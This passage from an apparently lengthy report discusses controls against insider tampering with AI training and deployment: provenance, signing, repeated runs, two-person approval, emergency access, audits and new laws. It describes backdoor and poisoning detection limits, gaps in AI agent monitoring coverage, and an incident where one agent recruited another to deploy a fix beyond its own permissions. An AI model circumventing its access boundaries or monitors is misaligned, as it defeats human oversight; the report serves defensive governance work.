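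Four people in the four jobs can still make the same mistake. If the filter writers and the evaluators both look for the same known kinds of misbehavior, both will miss an unfamiliar kind. Banerjee and Aarne think that testing a model's answers is unlikely to uncover a backdoor, because the evaluator doesn't know the trigger. They have more hope for methods that examine the weights directly, which can often detect backdoors that tests of its answers miss.

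Small research teams will struggle to fill four separate jobs, particularly where interns run the projects. They could share one engineer from another team to approve the start of large runs. None of this restrains an executive who can overrule everyone involved, which was the problem with Grok.

### Provenance, signatures and repeated runs

A provenance record for training data should show where each example came from and list every later filter and edit. For a web page, the source is the address and time of collection, and for text written by a model, it is the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* applies provenance, signing and change management to every phase from design to operation. Google's *Controls* asks developers to keep an inventory of their data, models and the tools that transform data, and to minimize internal access. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring a second person's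 approval to change a dataset, which *Controls* does not mention.

An accurate record of where training data came from does not make the data safe. The text that reached DeepSeek R1 came from public code repositories, and a record naming them would have raised no suspicion. Provenance records are more useful after someone finds a bad example, because the developer can then look for other data from the same source and identify the models trained on it.

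Signing protects a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) against changes after approval. The system hashes the file when someone approves it, adds a digital signature, and rejects any file that doesn't match. This would catch a substituted model, or an altered shared file like the one that allegedly stalled LlamaGen. It can't catch anything that was already in the file when it was signed, as happened with XZ Utils, where Jia Tan's signature on the backdoored release was genuine.

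During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed file to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the full state of the run at each step but expect storage problems. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. Saving only every thousandth step would reduce that to 200 terabytes but leave gaps in which someone could interfere.

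Repeating the run can fill some of those gaps. An auditor starts from a saved checkpoint, trains with the recorded data and software, and checks whether the result matches the next saved checkpoint. Like a reproducible build, this could expose changes made outside the record, such as an altered copy of PyTorch. But two runs without tampering usually differ slightly, because training involves random choices and large groups of processors don't always do their arithmetic in the same order, so auditors can't easily tell tampering from chance. Tian's colleagues allege that he exploited this uncertainty by replacing the numbers that control a run's random choices, among other changes. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training that gives identical results every time.

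Even if the two runs match perfectly, the recorded data may be poisoned, because the second run will reproduce the effects of any poison in it. Malka identified the same limit in the XZ case. To test a new dataset, a developer can train one model with it and another without it, then compare their behavior. This can reveal an unwanted change in ordinary behavior, such as more flattery, but will probably miss a backdoor because neither model receives the trigger.

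Developers would want to make this comparison with small models, because training a large one twice is very expensive. Souly and colleagues' result gives some support for this, because their smallest models were vulnerable to about the same number of documents as their largest. But the study of 24 models is evidence against it. If larger models learn harmful behavior from less data, a small model could pass the comparison while a large one trained on the same data fails.

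## The controls AI developers have promised and the law requires

The checks that might have exposed the tampering at ByteDance were cheap, but AI developers' published security commitments are most specific about theft of the weights, which requires different defenses. If a company limits transfers out of its storage to 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs more than two days to copy the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model. But a limit on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from changing how a chatbot behaves, which may require altering only one sentence of its system prompt.

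### Who can reach the weights

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. For unreleased weights, the framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logging and access controls that include multi-party approval.

Anthropic has published more detail. In October 2024 it described a plan to end standing access to its weights. An employee who needed them would give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device, get a colleague's approval and receive temporary access. By February 2026, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic required a second employee to approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources, and required users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. Temporary access also guards against role drift, since a permission that expires can't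 stay active after people forget about it, as Ronin's did.

Anthropic acknowledges that these controls might not stop some insiders. Its security standard at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, but in May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The February report defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition is based on access rather than skill, so it seems to include the employees whose requests a colleague has to approve. Two-person approval still helps if an outsider steals one of their accounts, but Anthropic does not claim that its standard would stop one of those employees from stealing the weights.

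OpenAI screens and trains its staff, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in restricted environments. It does not say which insiders it expects these measures to stop, so its commitment is harder to judge than Anthropic's narrower one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends much stricter controls across the industry once AI can automate AI research. Developers should then be able to argue that even malicious employees with the most access could not use their models to do catastrophic harm, including by modifying them without authorization. The restrictions should cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The policy also recommends protecting model weights at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

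For now, executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI make the final decisions on risk. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports, then inform the board and a trust that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing its risks with those other developers already pose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Both arrangements separate advice from approval, but the advisers can't block a launch by themselves.

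### Changes to code, prompts and training data

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that people reviewed most of the significant code for developing models and running infrastructure before it entered the company's shared codebases, but reviewed only some research code. A Claude model also compared the stated purpose of each change with its actual effects.

Anthropic has since handed more of this work to AI. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude now writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Clinton says the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Several AI agents review each change, and people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier code. At the planning stage, teams can approve their own projects if Claude rates the risk low enough.

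Clinton argues that agents with separate, narrow tasks "do not share biases and blindspots". Narrow tasks probably help, because an agent looking only at permissions may notice problems that a general reviewer would skip. But the agents presumably all run on Claude, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. Clinton also estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site, which is a real improvement but still misses most of them.

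An incident at Anthropic shows why human review is still useful. One of its agents could diagnose faults but not deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review stopped this. The first agent was apparently trying to do its job, but it had got around the separation between its duties and the other agent's. Clinton concluded that an agent's boundaries have to account for which other agents it can reach, and should be set by what the agent can access rather than by its instructions.

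Google's white paper *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check made when a program is deployed on Borg, the software that runs programs across Google's data centers. The system looks for evidence that the program came from reviewed code and can refuse to run it otherwise. SLSA grew out of this system. A check like this ensures that the code that runs is the code reviewers read, but model weights have no readable source code to review. The equivalent for weights is to compare their hash with that of the version that passed its tests.

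In *Controls*, Google also recommends that developers protect the data, models and code they use in ways that let others verify nobody has altered them. This is advice to the industry, not a description of Google's own practice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework, which covers internal deployments where a model might undermine human control. The framework's measures for these deployments are illustrative, so they commit DeepMind to less than a rule would.

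System prompts get less attention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no rule about who must approve a change to a prompt or to training data, although it has a careful procedure for changing the framework itself. The procedure specifies who may propose an update, important updates go to two boards, and OpenAI promises a public record of changes within 30 days. OpenAI may have unpublished internal rules for prompts. xAI and AWS have made more direct public commitments. xAI promised in 2025 to stop unreviewed prompt edits, and AWS requires peer review for production access.

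For training, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends limiting who can start or modify a run, vetting data suppliers and keeping backups of logs that nobody can alter. It does not recommend requiring a second person's approval. Limiting access by role might have kept an intern at ByteDance from altering shared training software, but it would not restrain someone whose job is to run the training.

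Anthropic's plans for training rely more on detection. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs that insiders, attackers or models have interfered. It has also built a prototype that checks whether its live service's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could expose a swapped model, but probably not a changed system prompt, because the weights would be the same.

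In October 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped routinely checking a sample of its post-training data and rewards against the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and a recent repeat again found nothing. These results are a good reason to drop a check meant for common problems, but they are weak evidence about rare sabotage, which a random sample will usually miss.

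Unintentional mistakes in training have already got past Anthropic's checks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several problems from the company's August 2026 report. In one, the program grading a model was exposed to a substantial amount of the model's reasoning, the kind of error that a search of the grader's inputs can find. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these errors, but they suggest its checks on training need more work.

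### Urgent fixes and emergency access

Developers have a reasonable case against adding approvals everywhere. Clinton reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that the company found it could move only as fast as people could review. Suppose a change used to take six hours to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the total falls from eight hours to two and three-quarters, so the work is only about three times as fast and review takes almost three-quarters of the time.

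This argument is much weaker for system prompts, because they change less often and a colleague on call can read a change in minutes. But sometimes nobody is available. OpenAI first reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy by changing its system prompt late on a Sunday night, and waiting until morning for approval would have prolonged the problem.

The usual answer is emergency access with later review, which engineers call "break-glass" access. An engineer declares an emergency and writes down the reason. The system gives her limited access for, say, an hour, and immediately alerts someone on another team. It records what she does in a log she cannot edit. Someone who was not involved reviews the change the next day. If nobody approves it within 24 hours, the system restores the last approved version, so a temporary fix can't become permanent without approval.

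Emergency access works best for changes that someone can undo, such as edits to a prompt. Restoring an earlier prompt that colleagues have already approved is safer still, and one person could reasonably do that at any time, much as a small group could pause Kelp's contracts. The emergency route should not allow anyone to delete training data, edit logs, change the approval rules or copy weights, which a later review could not recover if they were stolen.

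A dishonest employee could still invent an emergency. Whoever changed Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. in May 2025 might have done so, but a colleague would have received the alert at once. Frequent use of the emergency route is the main sign of misuse. If ten of a company's 500 prompt changes in a year use it, a reviewer can examine each one closely. If 200 do, staff are probably using it to avoid the queue, and the company should make ordinary approval faster.

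### A good design and a working control

Auditors assess separately whether a control would prevent or detect the problem if everyone followed it and whether it operated throughout a period. These public documents often do not distinguish the two questions. An auditor can answer the first by reading the rules and inspecting the system on one day, but needs records and tests covering several months to answer the second. SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a company's security controls, therefore comes in two versions. Type I covers design at a single date, and Type II also covers operation over a period.

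OpenAI says it undergoes Type II audits. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had tried to align its program broadly with the same standard. Either kind of report is useful only for the controls it covers, so a clean result for weight storage is not evidence that a second person approved each change to the system prompt.

To test a rule that nobody may change the live prompt alone, an auditor would want four kinds of evidence.

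| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access lists | Who can change the prompt or the approval settings | Shared passwords, and access that someone held briefly |
| Approval logs | Whether a different account approved each recorded change | Changes that never entered the log |
| Sampled changes | Whether prompts that went live had a proper approval | Rare violations outside the sample |
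| Attempted violations | Whether the system refuses an unapproved change | Routes the tester did not try |

The auditor should draw the sample from prompts that went live, not from the approval log. The log would leave out any change that skipped approval, just as Punjab National Bank's ledger left out the fraudulent guarantees. Even a sample of live prompts can miss violations if there are only a few. If a company makes 500 prompt changes in a year and two skip approval, an auditor who examines 60 at random has only about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the two. A program can compare all 500 with the approval records, so there is little reason to sample for this check. Sampling makes more sense for judging whether reviewers read what they approved, since that takes a person's time.

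The most direct way to test a hard block is to try to violate it. With the company's permission, a tester uses an ordinary engineer's account to submit a harmless prompt change without approval, then tries to approve it from the same account. Both attempts should fail and raise an alert. According to Clinton, Anthropic tests new AI code reviewers in a similar way, by trying to get malicious changes past them.

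A control that performs well in tests gives less protection if it does not run everywhere. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that an AI supervisor monitoring its internal coding agents caught 91% of the attacks in one set of 187 simulated cases. But for most employees, Anthropic guaranteed only that the supervisor would run on at least 10% of code edits and commands. If it had checked exactly 10% of actions, chosen at random, it would have caught about 9% of isolated attacks. The actual rate was probably higher because the supervisor also read the earlier actions in the session each time it ran.

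The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger gap, and Anthropic had to correct an earlier safety report after discovering it. Finding the gap required checking every service on a complete list, because testing the filters on services where they were switched on could not have revealed it.

OpenAI had gaps too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes ways for AI agents' actions to escape the company's monitoring. Reuters reports in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) that OpenAI has since said it patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR, the evaluation group that published the review, has not checked this.

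Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. The policy says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the right executives approved a risk report without judging whether the report was correct. That confirmation would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the approval procedure caught mistakes.

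### What the rules require

Governments have mostly asked developers to describe their controls. The table covers four sets of legal rules and one voluntary agreement.

| Rule | Key dates | Does it require separation of duties? | Does it require disclosure? | Does it require proof that controls work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Commission can enforce the underlying law since August 2, 2026 | Requires protection against insiders, but leaves much of the method open | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Partly, through security testing |
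| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Yes, a public framework | No outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Yes, a public framework | No outside audit |
| Illinois' SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Probably the same as California | Yes, a public framework | Annual independent audit |
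| White House accord | Auditors by December 31, 2026; standards by January 31, 2027 | Depends on the standards | Not the purpose of these deadlines | Outside auditors, but voluntary |

The EU code comes closest to addressing insiders directly. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models, and describe their security measures to the AI Office. Delaney and colleagues point out that the code binds only its signatories, though other developers must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is unclear about whether it covers models that a company uses only internally.

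California and New York have nearly identical rules on internal use. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. It must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues note that developers must follow the framework they publish, but neither law sets a minimum standard for it.

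This gives published promises more force. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California law, so its statement about multi-party approval for unreleased weights is part of a plan it has to follow. But a developer that promises less has fewer obligations, and could meet these requirements without ever promising that two people will approve a change to its system prompt.

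Public disclosure also carries a security risk. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators the details of insider defenses in a confidential annex, because a public version could help a malicious employee. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the controls that matter most for separation of duties. An independent auditor can still examine them without publishing the details.

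Illinois will be the first US state to require such audits every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Auditors who only compare a company's policies with the law will learn how its controls are designed, but they will need access to live systems and their records to learn whether approvals happened.

The White House accord could bring auditors in sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, the White House said on December 3. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will arrive before they have a common standard to apply. They can examine the design of existing controls right away, but a company that starts keeping proper approval records in February 2027 will not have six months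 of evidence until August.
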